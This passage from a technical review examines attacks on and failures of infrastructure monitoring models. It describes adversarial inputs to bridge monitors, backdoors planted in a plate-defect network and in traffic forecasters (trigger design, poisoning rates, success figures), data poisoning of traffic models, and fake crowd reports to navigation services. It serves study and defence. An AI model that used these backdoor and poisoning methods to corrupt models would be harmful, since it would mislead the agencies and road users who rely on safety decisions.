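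Random noise with an average size of 0.003 lowered the accuracy to 94.0%, while an attack of the same size lowered it to 26.8%, about what guessing among four states would give. In the table, BIM takes many small gradient steps, and C&W searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The last column shows a version of adversarial training by Yang and colleagues, which adds a loss term that groups examples of the same state together inside the network and separates different states.

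| Test on the model bridge | Ordinary training (% correct) | Standard adversarial training (% correct) | Version by Yang and colleagues (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.5 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| BIM, with the model's weights | 26.8 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| C&W, with the model's weights | 1.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BIM, through a surrogate | 75.5 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| C&W, through a surrogate | 93.7 | 92.6 | 95.5 |

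Without an attack, the new version is more accurate than the standard one, but it is hardly better against attacks that use the weights, and both fail against C&W. It does better on the Los Alamos frame, where Yang and colleagues report an improvement of about 30 points over the second-best method against C&W. In their own results, however, the second-best method is another defence, distillation, which is 17 points behind.

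Attacks on the bridge model were much less effective without access to its weights, though BIM with a surrogate model still caused wrong answers for a quarter of the samples. All of these attacks edited recorded data rather than shaking the bridge to produce the false signal, so a real attacker would need access to the sensors or the data link.

The accuracy figures also count any wrong state as a success for the attack, whether the error might bring an inspection forward (one crack mistaken for two) or prevent it (two cracks mistaken for none). Yang and colleagues show an example of the second kind but don't report the two separately. Each sample contains about 20 readings per sensor, taken at 8,192 a second, so it covers about 2.4 milliseconds of a 15-second crossing. A monitor that combined thousands of samples could correct scattered mistakes, but not an attack that pushed most of the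 samples towards the same wrong state.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems*, apply attacks and defences to a deep-learning bridge monitor that uses the vibrations from passing traffic. They consider attacks that make a healthy bridge look damaged and attacks that make a damaged one look healthy.

*Deceiving Defect Detection*, a September 2025 presentation by researchers at CEA-List, a French technology institute, describes the experiment that comes closest to a maintenance decision. Sensors send waves through a metal plate, and a network estimates the position and radius of any defect. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For each training example, they added a copy that contained the trigger and gave the defect's radius as zero. They counted an attack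 as successful if the estimated radius fell below 1 mm, small enough that the plate would need no intervention.

The attack succeeded 85.7% to 98.2% of the time with a digital trigger, but only 51.8% of the time with an object on the plate, because the object disturbed the waves and interfered with the signal from the defect. The physical attack worked if both the object and the defect were far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed if one blocked the other. By June 2026, CEA-List's *SHM* (2026) reported success in more than 80% of physical tests.

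The network's normal error in estimating the radius averages 1.51 mm, which is larger than the 1 mm threshold. Some small defects could therefore fall below the threshold without an attack, so an attack's success rate should be compared with how often this happens. When the training data included the physical trigger, the network's average error on normal data rose to 2.06 mm. This is an increase of more than a third, though the presentation calls it a slight loss, and a buyer who tested the model carefully might notice it.

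Conditions on a real bridge differ greatly from those on a plate, because temperature and traffic change the bridge's vibrations and can mask or imitate damage. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) validates learned damage detection on three bridges in use. It sets a separate alarm threshold for each bridge from readings in its reference condition, and measures false alarms over a season of changing temperatures. The published attacks described here have not been tested under those conditions. Temperature changes might disrupt an attacker's carefully calculated signal, or make it harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

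### Who would gain

A survey vendor usually earns the same whether a road is good or bad, so its motive for falsifying data is to avoid work, above all the cost of repeating a survey the agency has rejected. A dishonest vendor could copy last year's results for a road it never drove and add small random changes. The copied results would easily pass a comparison between years, and faking them requires no knowledge of neural networks.

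A contractor whose warranty covers the road surface has a stronger interest in the score. Suppose 20 lane-miles need a thin surface treatment at Iowa's price of $25,000 each. The contractor saves $500,000 if the damage stays out of the survey results until the warranty expires. Falsifying the results would require help from somebody with access to the data. The contractor could instead fill the visible cracks shortly before the survey vehicle comes, which might be cheap and even legitimate but would leave the weak structure underneath.

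Agencies can have motives to rate roads either too low or too high. Low ratings support a request for more money, and high ratings help to meet a target. For example, if an agency has 1,000 road sections, 52 of them poor, and its target allows no more than 5% to be poor, it can meet the target by changing the ratings of two sections from poor to fair. The people who could change the ratings may also be the ones who check them.

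An outside saboteur gains little from tampering with pavement data, because the effect takes months to appear and an engineer may correct the error first. A bridge monitor is a better target, since an alarm can close a bridge within hours. Champneys and colleagues point out that repeated false alarms also do lasting harm, because operators lose confidence in the system. They worry about sub-standard vendors too. Public authorities could keep these vendors out by demanding to see how a monitoring system works, but publishing the design makes it easier to attack with full knowledge of the system.

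Road construction rules already require checks on a contractor's own measurements. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) requires validation of any test data that a state uses to decide whether to accept the work, unless the data come from the state or its agent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires an independent programme to evaluate the people and equipment that do the testing, and a system for resolving disputes when the contractor's results differ from the state's. These rules are a useful model for condition surveys, but they are not evidence of how often anyone falsifies data.

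### What the US data-quality rule covers

The federal rule on pavement condition data, 23 CFR 490.319, requires each state transportation department to run a data quality management programme. The requirement applies however the data are collected, so it covers surveys scored by software. The programme must have at least five parts, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site. The last column is an assessment of how well each part would work against fraud.

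| Required part | Accidental error it can catch | Use against deliberate falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and certification of equipment | A laser that has drifted | None if the change happens after the survey |
| Certification of people who collect data manually | Poor training | Little, since a trained person can lie, and a model isn't a person |
| Quality control before and during collection | A fault that develops on the road | Little if the vendor knows which sites the agency uses for tests |
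| Sampling, review and checks of data | Wrong scores | Good, if the checkers are independent and take new measurements |
| Error resolution and acceptance criteria | A batch with too many mistakes | Depends on how many bad sections the criteria allow |

States had to submit their programmes to FHWA for approval by 18 May 2018. A National Academies review that year collected programmes from 29 state agencies. According to FHWA's guidance on the rule, errors often come from equipment malfunctions, operator mistakes, computer glitches and mechanical failures, all of which are accidental. An agency can fully comply with the rule without considering who might have a reason to falsify a score.

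### How much a random check can miss

If somebody has falsified a share p of the sections, and an agency checks n sections at random, the chance that it misses all the false ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of sections have false results, a random check of 100 sections has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of missing them all. If 0.1% have false results, the chance is about 90%.

| Share of sections falsified | Chance that 100 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
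|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that a checker recognises every false section they see. If they recognise only half, 2% falsification is as hard to find as 1% would be by a checker who recognises them all. Rerunning the same software on edited images would not reveal any false sections, because it would give the same wrong score.

Even if a re-survey finds a false section, the county's data may still be accepted. The older Texas rule described earlier accepted the data even if almost one in ten of the re-surveyed sections were off by more than 15 points. If 2% of sections were falsified, a sample of 100 would contain two of them on average, and the county would normally pass. A change of 3.6 points, enough to keep the Iowa road out of the poor category, wouldn't by itself count as a discrepancy.

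An agency is much more likely to catch false scores with the same number of checks if it checks sections that score just above the treatment threshold. Suppose somebody has raised the scores of seven of the 7,299 sections in the Bryan district of Texas just enough to avoid treatment, and that 300 sections in the district, including those seven, score slightly above the threshold. A random check of 100 sections from the whole district would miss all seven about 91% of the time. Choosing the 100 at random from those 300 would cut this to about 6%. An attacker who knew about the policy could raise the scores further to keep the sections out of that group, but a larger change is more likely to fail the comparison with last year's survey.

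## Poisoned training data and false crowd reports

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that developers use to train or update a model. An edited photograph of a road changes that road's condition score, and if a road agency later trains a crack detector on the photograph, the edit can also change the scores of other roads. Researchers have used data poisoning to make traffic forecasting models fail when an attacker chooses, though only in experiments on recorded data. The best-known deception of a working traffic service used a cart full of phones and did not rely on any weakness in a neural network.

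### When live data becomes training data

A false live reading affects the outputs that depend on it, and the harm normally ends soon after the false readings stop. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the model can make errors even on accurate readings until somebody retrains it on clean data. Accidental labelling mistakes can have the same effect, but an attacker chooses where to put the errors.

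A false crowd report also becomes poisoned training data when a system stores its live readings and learns from them later. Suppose a service takes the average of the last ten Tuesdays as the normal 8am speed on a road where traffic always moves at 60 mph. A false reading of 10 mph one Tuesday misleads drivers for a few minutes, then lowers the "normal" speed to 55 mph for the next ten weeks.

A forecaster reuses each reading many times. Every training example pairs a stretch of past readings with the readings that followed, and the next example starts one reading later. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, calculate that k false readings in a row enter

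L + H + k − 1

examples, where L is the number of past readings in each example and H the number to forecast. For the typical forecaster described earlier, L and H are both 12. A single false reading therefore enters 24 examples, 12 times as an input and 12 times as part of the correct answer.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Someone who attacks a finished model only has to search for a bad input. Someone who poisons a model has to work out how it will change when the operator trains it on the corrupted records. Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a survey of the field, write this as one optimization inside another. In simplified form:

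choose P, within the attacker's limits, to maximize O(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimizes Loss(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean data, P is the set of corrupted records, and θ again stands for the model's weights. The second line describes the operator's ordinary training, which produces the weights θ*. O measures what the attacker wants from those weights, such as a large forecast error. Each new choice of P requires another round of training, so attackers of deep networks usually use a surrogate model and approximate the result.

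Physical limits in traffic models make it harder to search for effective poisoned data, because the fitted model can respond differently to a change in one direction than to an equal change in the other. In *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attacker whose objective is x + 2|x|. This function has no gradient at x = 0, but it rises by 3 per unit to the right and only 1 per unit to the left, so the attacker should go right. They use such one-sided slopes to steer a model towards a version the attacker has chosen, such as one that classifies trucks as bikes. They prove that the method can reach any attainable target under certain conditions, but they assume that the attacker knows the model and all its training data. They demonstrate the method on a lane-change detector that doesn't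 use a neural network.

### Sources and purposes

In their survey, Wang and colleagues group attacks by the source of the data and by how many people the attacker wants to affect. These are some of their examples:

| Data source | Attack | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in vehicles | False satellite positions | Lead a vehicle off its route | One road user |
| Messages from vehicles to signals | Invented arrivals | Delay a junction | Local |
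| Freeway ramp meters | Altered control of the meters | Cause congestion, or help someone escape the police | Local or network |
| Stored phone locations | Fake users and trips | Reroute drivers, or distort records of how people travel | Network |

The survey uses "data poisoning" loosely, to include false live input, and notes that most of the attacks happen while a system is in use. It also counts the attacks on traffic forecasts by Zhu, Liu and their colleagues as poisoning, although the versions described earlier altered the readings given to a trained model. A reader who took the survey's title literally would overestimate the amount of research on corrupted training data.

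The survey also criticizes most studies for assuming that the attacker knows the whole system, and some for not explaining why anyone would carry out the attack. Its ratings of likelihood and impact are tentative because there is little record of past attacks to check them against.

### Poisoning a queue estimate

In a University of Washington dissertation, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, Wang (2023) attacked two models that estimate traffic conditions from partial data. The first estimates the length of the queue at a traffic signal. Some vehicles report wirelessly when they cross two virtual lines, one before the junction and one after it. In each signal cycle, the model fits a straight line to these vehicles' delays. Vehicles that arrive later in the cycle wait less, and the queue length is proportional to the arrival time at which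 the fitted line reaches zero delay.

An invented example shows how little the attacker has to change:

| Arrival time (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True delay (seconds) | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Reported delay (seconds) | 26 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 14 |

The line through the true delays reaches zero at 60 seconds. Changing two of the five delays by 4 seconds each moves that point to about 79 seconds, so the estimated queue is 31% longer. The vehicles still leave in the order they arrived, which Wang requires to keep the false data believable.

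In the dissertation, too, vehicles at the head and tail of the queue had the most influence. The estimator limits the slope of its line because a queue can clear only so fast. The attack reached that limit after 12 rounds of changes. After that, a standard gradient attack sometimes reduced the error it had caused, while Wang's one-sided method kept increasing the error, though more slowly.

This estimator fits a new line to its live data in every cycle, so that data is also its training data. The attack therefore both poisons the training data and falsifies the live input, and its direct effect ends with the cycle.

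Wang's defence uses a wired loop detector to make a second estimate of the queue. An isolation forest, a common method for finding unusual values, looks at the difference between the two estimates over three cycles. If it raises an alarm, the loop's estimate replaces the one from the vehicles. Wang tested this on a simulated junction, altering the reports of a few vehicles in randomly chosen cycles, with two levels of ordinary measurement error:

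| Result | Smaller measurement error | Larger measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked cycles detected | 60% | 41% |
| Alarms that were correct | 58% | 28% |
| Average queue error, no defence | 18% | 28% |
| Average queue error, with defence | 14% | 25% |
| Altered vehicles identified | 21% | 18% |

The defence did slightly better than three standard methods for fitting data that contain outliers. However, it needs a working loop, and the loop's own estimates were close to the true queue throughout the simulation, so an agency with one could use those estimates instead. Vehicle reports are most useful at junctions without a loop, where this defence isn't available.

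The second model is a clearer case of poisoning because it learns once from stored records. It uses GPS data to separate cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and braking vary. Acceleration originally had more than four times the weight of braking, and Wang wanted to make the two equal. Slight changes to six records were enough, and common anomaly detectors did not find them. Adding nine fake records also worked. An older method needed only four, but it put them at the edge of the allowed values, where they would be easy to notice.

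Neither model is a neural network. Wang chose them partly because more advanced models build on the same principles. But a deep forecaster learns from far more data, so six records would probably have much less effect on it.

### Backdoors in traffic forecasts

For a backdoor like the one in the metal-plate experiment, Wang and colleagues give a version of the two-level problem in which the attacker minimizes

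(error on ordinary data) − (error on data with the trigger)

An early traffic example, from 2021, involved automated vehicles with controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. According to the survey, a chosen pattern in the surrounding traffic could make such a vehicle slow down and start a stop-and-go wave, or accelerate into the car in front, which the researchers called an insurance attack. Road agencies don't run these controllers, but they would have to deal with the resulting jams.

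Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, applied data poisoning to forecasting models of the kind an agency might use. At chosen moments in the training data, they replaced four readings with a small fluctuation, the trigger, and the next seven with the traffic pattern they wanted the model to predict. A model trained on this data learns to predict the pattern after the trigger. They chose moments that an ordinary model forecasts badly, because those proved easier to poison. A second network designed the triggers using only earlier readings, because later ones would not yet exist in a live feed.

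They tested three forecasters on three sets of Californian traffic-flow data, named PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08. The table shows average differences in vehicles per five minutes:

| Data | Normal error, clean model | Normal error, poisoned model | Gap to attacker's pattern, clean model | Gap to attacker's pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 17.5 |
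| PEMS04 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 46.8 | 26.2 |
| PEMS08 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 40.7 | 21.5 |

The poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they normally follow real traffic when the trigger was present. They were otherwise about as accurate as clean models, so an ordinary validation test would not reveal the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues report poisoning 3% of time steps at 30% of sensors, but the 3% counts only the time steps they selected as starting points for an attack. Each attack overwrites 11 readings, so up to 33% of the readings at those sensors may be false, or about 10% of the whole dataset. PEMS03 has 358 sensors, so the attacker would have to alter past readings from about 107 of them. The attack still worked with half as many starting points.

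Attackers didn't always need a carefully designed trigger. On the PEMS03 dataset, random triggers brought one forecaster's predictions within 15.7 vehicles of the attacker's pattern, compared with 14.05 for designed triggers. Random triggers had no effect on another forecaster.

Obioma and colleagues tested this attack and three newer ones with a stricter measure. They counted how often a forecast was closer to the attacker's pattern than to the real traffic, then subtracted the rate for the same model without the trigger, because some forecasts land near the pattern by chance. For the method of Lin and colleagues, the difference averaged 64 percentage points over five datasets, three of them traffic data. Obioma and colleagues' own defence reduced it to 1.3 points.

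The defence relies on the attacker having to teach the model the wrong answer. If a model trains by minimizing squared error, the trigger can shift its ideal forecast only by the average amount that the attacker shifted the answers following similar triggers. To make the model forecast 30 vehicles too few, the attacker must plant answers that are 30 too low on average, though individual answers can vary.

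The software therefore looks for patterns that recur more often than the time of day explains. It then replaces the answers for each suspicious sensor with estimates from the other sensors. The inputs don't change, so the trigger stays in the training data, but ordinary traffic now follows it. Even when the attacker knew the whole defence and could test poisoned data against it in advance, the trigger's effect fell from 73–95 points to at most 1.5.

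This is strong evidence that the method works against the published attacks, but it assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of the sensors and that their correct readings can be predicted from the rest. The first assumption would fail if a supplier falsified the whole archive.

### What each attacker needs

| Target | Access before or during training | Access during use |
|---|---|---|
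| Queue estimator | None, because it fits new data every cycle | Reports from a few vehicles |
| Car and truck classifier | Some stored GPS records | None |
| Traffic forecaster with a backdoor | The archive for many sensors | The live feed from those sensors |
| Vehicle controller with a backdoor | The controller's training | Nearby vehicles that create the trigger |
| Plate inspection with a backdoor, described earlier | The training data | The sensor data, or an object on the plate |

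The forecast backdoor would be hard for an outsider to use, because they would have to get into the archive, wait for the agency to train a model on it, and then alter the live feed as well. An attacker who controls the live feed could attack the trained model directly, but the backdoor lets them produce a forecast chosen in advance with only a small trigger.

A company that supplies both the historical data and the live feed already has all the access an attacker needs. A company that trains the model could also plant a backdoor without changing the agency's archive, so cleaning the archive would not reveal it. Wang and colleagues point out that several parties often take part in training and may notice crude changes. That protection is weaker if one vendor does everything.

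### A cart full of phones

Navigation services are the hardest to protect from false data because almost anyone with a phone can contribute, and a service may both act on a report immediately and store it for training.

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart containing 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps. As the cart moved slowly along nearly empty streets, the map changed their colour from green to red, which indicates heavy congestion.

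The 99 phones were really there and moving slowly, so their reports were essentially true. The mistake was to treat them as a queue of slow cars. Checking that each report came from a genuine phone would not have prevented this mistake.

Suppose the cart moves at 3 mph on a street with ten cars going 30 mph, each with one phone. The average speed of all the phones is

(99 × 3 + 10 × 30) / 109 ≈ 5.5 mph

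The median usually copes better with false values, but here it is even less accurate, at 3 mph, because most of the phones are in the cart. If the service counted phones that move together as one vehicle, the average would be 27.5 mph. The same rule would also stop the service from mistaking a bus full of passengers for a traffic jam.

The stunt with the cart of slow phones did not depend on deep learning. Later in 2020, Google and its sister company DeepMind described a graph neural network that predicts arrival times for Google Maps. Slow phones could presumably mislead that network, but they would also mislead a simple average. The stunt was data poisoning only if Google stored the reports and trained a model on them. Even then, one afternoon would probably have had little effect among months of normal traffic, but a cart on the same street every week might have changed the model's predictions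 for that street.

*Ghost Riders* (2018) showed that software imitating phones could report false congestion to the navigation app Waze and make it reroute other drivers. The researchers proposed having real phones confirm when they have been near each other, which simulated phones can't do. This would expose simulated phones but not the ones in Weckert's cart, which were real and close together. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that adds fake location records to distort a map of how people travel. Planners use such maps, so the damage could last much longer than a false traffic jam.

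It is unclear how much operators have changed since, or whether the same stunt would still work. Google said afterward that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not yet solved the problem of carts. The survey reports that Google Maps filters out some false location data.

An operator may not need to identify every fake phone. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) groups possible attacks by the best way to route traffic in response, then chooses which roads need sensors to tell the groups apart. The operator doesn't have to distinguish between attacks in the same group, because the best routes are the same. The paper illustrates the method on a standard model of Anaheim, California, with more than 900 road links.

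## Failures without an attacker

Most of the model errors that a road agency sees will have no attacker behind them. Rain, a new camera, a careless label or a dead detector can cause the same wrong output as deliberate tampering. Four terms describe most of these problems:

| Term | Meaning | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | Ordinary damage to an input | Rain on a lens blurs a crack |
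| Distribution shift | A difference between the conditions in training and in use | A detector trained on one county's asphalt receives images of another county's concrete |
| Label error | A wrong answer in the training or test data | Somebody labels a shadow as a crack |
| Miscalibration | A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right | A model is 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time |

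The categories overlap. Rain on a lens is also a distribution shift if every training image was dry.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

A test for natural corruption usually measures the average loss over many images x and many ordinary corruptions c:

average of L(θ, c(x), y)

A test for attacks looks for the largest loss that any change within the attack budget can cause. A model's average failure rate can fall sharply while its result on this test hardly improves. Suppose that a crack detector fails on 100 of 1,000 simulated rain patterns, and retraining fixes 99 of them. The failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but an attacker who can find and reproduce the last pattern still succeeds every time.

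Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to weather either, because attack tests often allow only small changes to each pixel. The segmentation tests described earlier allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, but haze that halved an image's contrast around a mid-grey of 128 would darken a pixel from 200 to 164, a change of 36 steps.

The average also depends on how often each condition occurs. If a detector misses 5% of cracks on dry days and 20% on wet ones, and one survey day in ten is wet, it misses 6.5% overall. An agency can estimate the share of wet days from weather records.

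### Noise and blur in pavement images

In *Robustness Evaluation of a JEPA-Based Model and YOLO for Pavement Distress Classification*, Amiri, Golroo and colleagues compared two kinds of network on degraded images. They used 2,000 pavement photographs, half showing linear cracks and half alligator cracking, and kept 100 of each for the test.

One network was a version of YOLOv11 that assigns a single label to each image. The other used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which first learns from unlabelled images by predicting a numerical summary of a hidden part from the visible parts. It divides each image into patches. One version averages the results from all the patches, and another uses the result from the first patch, which by the last layer contains information from the whole image.

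The test images had three kinds of simulated damage. Blur, which imitates poor focus, used squares of 65 to 105 pixels. Gaussian noise, which imitates a sensor in poor light, had a standard deviation of 60 to 120 brightness steps. Salt-and-pepper noise, which imitates transmission errors, turned pixels white or black at nominal rates of 30% to 90%. The program could pick the same pixel more than once, so about 41% of pixels (e^−0.9) stayed intact at the nominal 90% rate.

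The scores below are the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the two crack types. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct (precision) with the share of real cases it finds (recall).

| Damage | YOLOv11 | JEPA, average of patches | JEPA, first patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Strongest blur | 94.5 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 93.4 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
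| Salt-and-pepper, 30% | 92.9 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 60% | 80.4 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 90% | 67.1 | 7.1 | 61.7 |

YOLOv11 lost 4 points under the strongest blur, while the JEPA versions lost about 12. JEPA led by 1.5 points under Gaussian noise, and Amiri and colleagues recommend it for that condition, but the lead is no larger than the uncertainty in either score, so the test doesn't clearly show that JEPA is better. The averaging version of JEPA failed under heavy salt-and-pepper noise because it labelled almost every image as alligator cracking.

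The direction of the errors would matter more to an agency than the scores. At the highest level of salt-and-pepper noise, YOLOv11 recognised 95% of linear cracks but only 45% of alligator cracking, while the first-patch JEPA recognised 40% and 92%. Every test image showed one type or the other, so each missed case of one type was classified as the other. Iowa's formula gives alligator cracking four times the weight of longitudinal cracking. YOLOv11's errors would therefore tend to make roads look better than they are, and JEPA's to make them look worse, even though the two models' scores are close.

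The comparison probably understates how well YOLOv11 would do in practice. Amiri and colleagues turned off its data augmentation, the random changes to training images that help a network cope with variation, while JEPA kept the benefit of its earlier training. The test had no images of undamaged road, so it can't show how often noise hides a crack completely or creates a false one. It also left out rain and motion blur.

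*Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) uses real weather images from New York State's roadside cameras. Its model recognised 90% of dry roads but only 77% of scenes with poor visibility, and more than a third of its poor-visibility labels were wrong. A separate model recognised 88% of obstructed views, so it would miss about one in eight.

### Crack detectors on unfamiliar roads

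*Coarse-to-Fine Crack Cue for Robust Crack Detection* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests crack detection on damaged images and unfamiliar surfaces together. Its method, CrackCue, relies on cracks being thin and dark. It replaces each small block of pixels with its brightest value, which removes most of the crack, and a network then restores the background's texture. Subtracting this background from the original image leaves mainly the crack, which a detector receives as an extra input. Shadows and dim light affect both the original image and the restored background, so the subtraction largely cancels them out.

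They trained three existing detectors on 260 pavement photographs and tested them on three other collections, two of pavement and one of stone. They also tried LIOT, an older method that keeps only the order of brightness between neighbouring pixels. These are average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Unaltered images | Defocus blur | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.870 | 0.739 | 0.668 |
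| U-Net with LIOT | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.814 |
| U-Net with CrackCue | 0.905 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| CrackFormer | 0.832 | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| CrackFormer with LIOT | 0.881 | 0.597 | 0.768 |
| CrackFormer with CrackCue | 0.900 | 0.751 | 0.813 |
| DeepCrack | 0.901 | 0.754 | 0.540 |
| DeepCrack with LIOT | 0.911 | 0.759 | 0.775 |
| DeepCrack with CrackCue | 0.924 | 0.810 | 0.864 |

DeepCrack was the best of the three original detectors on unaltered images but the worst at low contrast, so an agency that chose it for its results on unaltered images could get poor results in bad light. LIOT improved every detector at low contrast but made two of them worse under blur, so two natural corruptions can need different remedies. CrackCue helped in every case, but DeepCrack still lost 11 points under blur, and U-Net ran at less than half its original speed.

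All these scores use the confidence cut-off that works best on each test collection. Liu and colleagues could find that cut-off only because they had the correct answers. An agency on an unfamiliar road would have to guess it and would probably do worse.

A road damage detector doesn't necessarily perform worse in another country. *Self-Supervised Visual Prompting for Cross-Domain Road Damage Detection* (2025) reports results for a model trained on Japanese images with a method meant to help it adapt. Its mean average precision was 89.5% on Indian roads and 88.7% on Czech ones, but only 38.1% on another dataset, CNRDD. Models trained on the Indian or Czech images scored about as low on CNRDD.

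This is probably because the Japanese, Indian and Czech images belong to one series. *StructDamage* (Ijaz, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which compares 32 collections of damage images, describes that series as images taken with phones mounted in vehicles, with boxes drawn around the damage. Other collections use different cameras and labels, and half of the 32 have at most two classes. Simply combining them causes another shift in the data, because a crack that is eight pixels wide at one resolution may be two pixels wide at another. The Texas detectors lost accuracy in a new county of the same state, which also suggests that an agency can't judge the risk from distance alone.

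### When the labels are wrong

SDNET2018 is a public collection of about 56,000 small photographs of concrete bridge decks, walls and pavements, each labelled as cracked or uncracked. Kamada, Iwasaki and Ichimura (2020) trained a network on this collection in *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection*. The network's output differed from the label on 214 of 6,273 test images, an accuracy of 96.6%. Experts then examined these images and judged that about half were mislabelled.

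If the network was right on 107 of the 214 disagreements, its accuracy rises to 98.3%. But the experts didn't check the other 6,059 images, where the network and the label agree but could both be wrong. If both were wrong on 1% of those images, the true accuracy would be 97.3%. At 2%, it would be 96.4%, slightly below the original figure.

Label errors distort the results for cracks much more, because only 810 of the test images have a "cracked" label. The network classified 954 images as cracked, and 775 of them, or 81%, have that label. If half of the remaining 179 do show cracks, the share of correct detections rises to about 91%. An agency that relied on the labels could reject a good detector for raising too many false alarms.

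If 107 test labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would agree with at most 98.3% of the labels. Kamada and colleagues then adjusted the network to give the labelled answer in cases scored as errors, which raised its accuracy to between 99.4% and 99.7%. If the experts are right, the adjusted network must be reproducing some of the labelling mistakes. Kamada and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment follows a label whether or not it is correct. They also call the mislabelled images adversarial examples, although nobody altered them to mislead a model.

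Some of the wrong labels may reflect a different definition of a crack. The experts applied a Japanese standard to American photographs, some of which show cracks only 0.06 mm wide. People also disagree when they use the same standard. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that non-experts who independently labelled the same images of infrastructure reached a recognition quality of only 25%, where 100% means they all marked the same defects. After expert review, the main remaining doubt was whether a dark line was a crack or a shadow.

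Labels can leave out real damage even when professionals check them. *YOLO26-RD* (Youwai, Chaipetch and colleagues, 2026) used images from commercial road surveys in Thailand, where one member of an engineering team labelled each image and a second engineer reviewed it. A check of 113 confident detections that counted as false alarms found that most were real damage missing from the labels. The detector's measured precision was therefore too low. Missing labels can also make recall look too high, because damage that neither the engineers nor the model found doesn't count as a miss. Even on the labelled damage, a standard detector missed 10% of alligator cracking, 16% of other cracks and 34% of patches.

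### Confidence that does not match accuracy

An agency could use a model's confidence to decide which images a person should check, but this works only if the confidence is roughly right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A tester sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

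Take 100 crack predictions in two groups:

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. The average confidence and the accuracy over all 100 predictions are both 81%, so comparing these averages would show no problem. But if people check only the low-confidence group, they miss nine errors in the other group, where the model's confidence implied three.

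*Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports both over-confident and under-confident predictions in crack-recognition models. As part of the remedy, the program makes small adversarial changes to the values in the network's last layers for each training image and counts the steps, up to five, needed to change the predicted label. On three datasets, predictions that took more steps to change were more often correct.

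Training then adds a second term to the ordinary loss. For each pair of step counts, this term takes the average confidence of the images that were easier to change minus that of the images that were harder to change. Reducing the loss pushes confidence down on fragile predictions and up on stable ones. Comparing groups worked better than comparing individual images, and on one dataset gave an ECE of 0.20% instead of 4.19%.

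| Method | ECE on SDNET2018 (%) | ECE on BRIDGE2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier crack classifiers | 8.8 to 10.4 | 6.0 to 7.2 |
| Best of six existing calibration methods | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 network | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, VGG16 network | 6.8 | 2.2 |

BRIDGE2024 is Chen and colleagues' own collection of drone photographs of bridges. On it, their method is much better than ordinary crack classifiers, but with ResNet-50 it is only 0.2 to 0.3 points better than the best existing calibration methods, and they do not report how much the results could vary by chance. They also report 91.6% accuracy on SDNET2018 for a network that recognises 82.7% of one class and 73.3% of the other. With two classes, overall accuracy must lie between those two numbers, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or unusually defined.

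The SDNET2018 results also depend on the disputed labels. If a model is confident about a real crack that isn't labeled as one, ECE counts the prediction as over-confident. The experiment doesn't test whether the calibrated model resists attacks better, and better calibration alone is no reason to expect that it does.

### Gaps in pavement records

Pavement records often have gaps because a sensor failed or nobody surveyed the road that year. An agency can drop the sections with missing scores or estimate their scores (imputation). Dropping them is safe only if the gaps are unrelated to pavement condition. Suppose that 80 sections score 90 and 20 score 50, for an average of 82. If flooding keeps the survey vehicle away from ten of the poor sections and the agency drops them, the average of the rest is 85.6, and the share of poor sections appears to fall from 20% to 11%.

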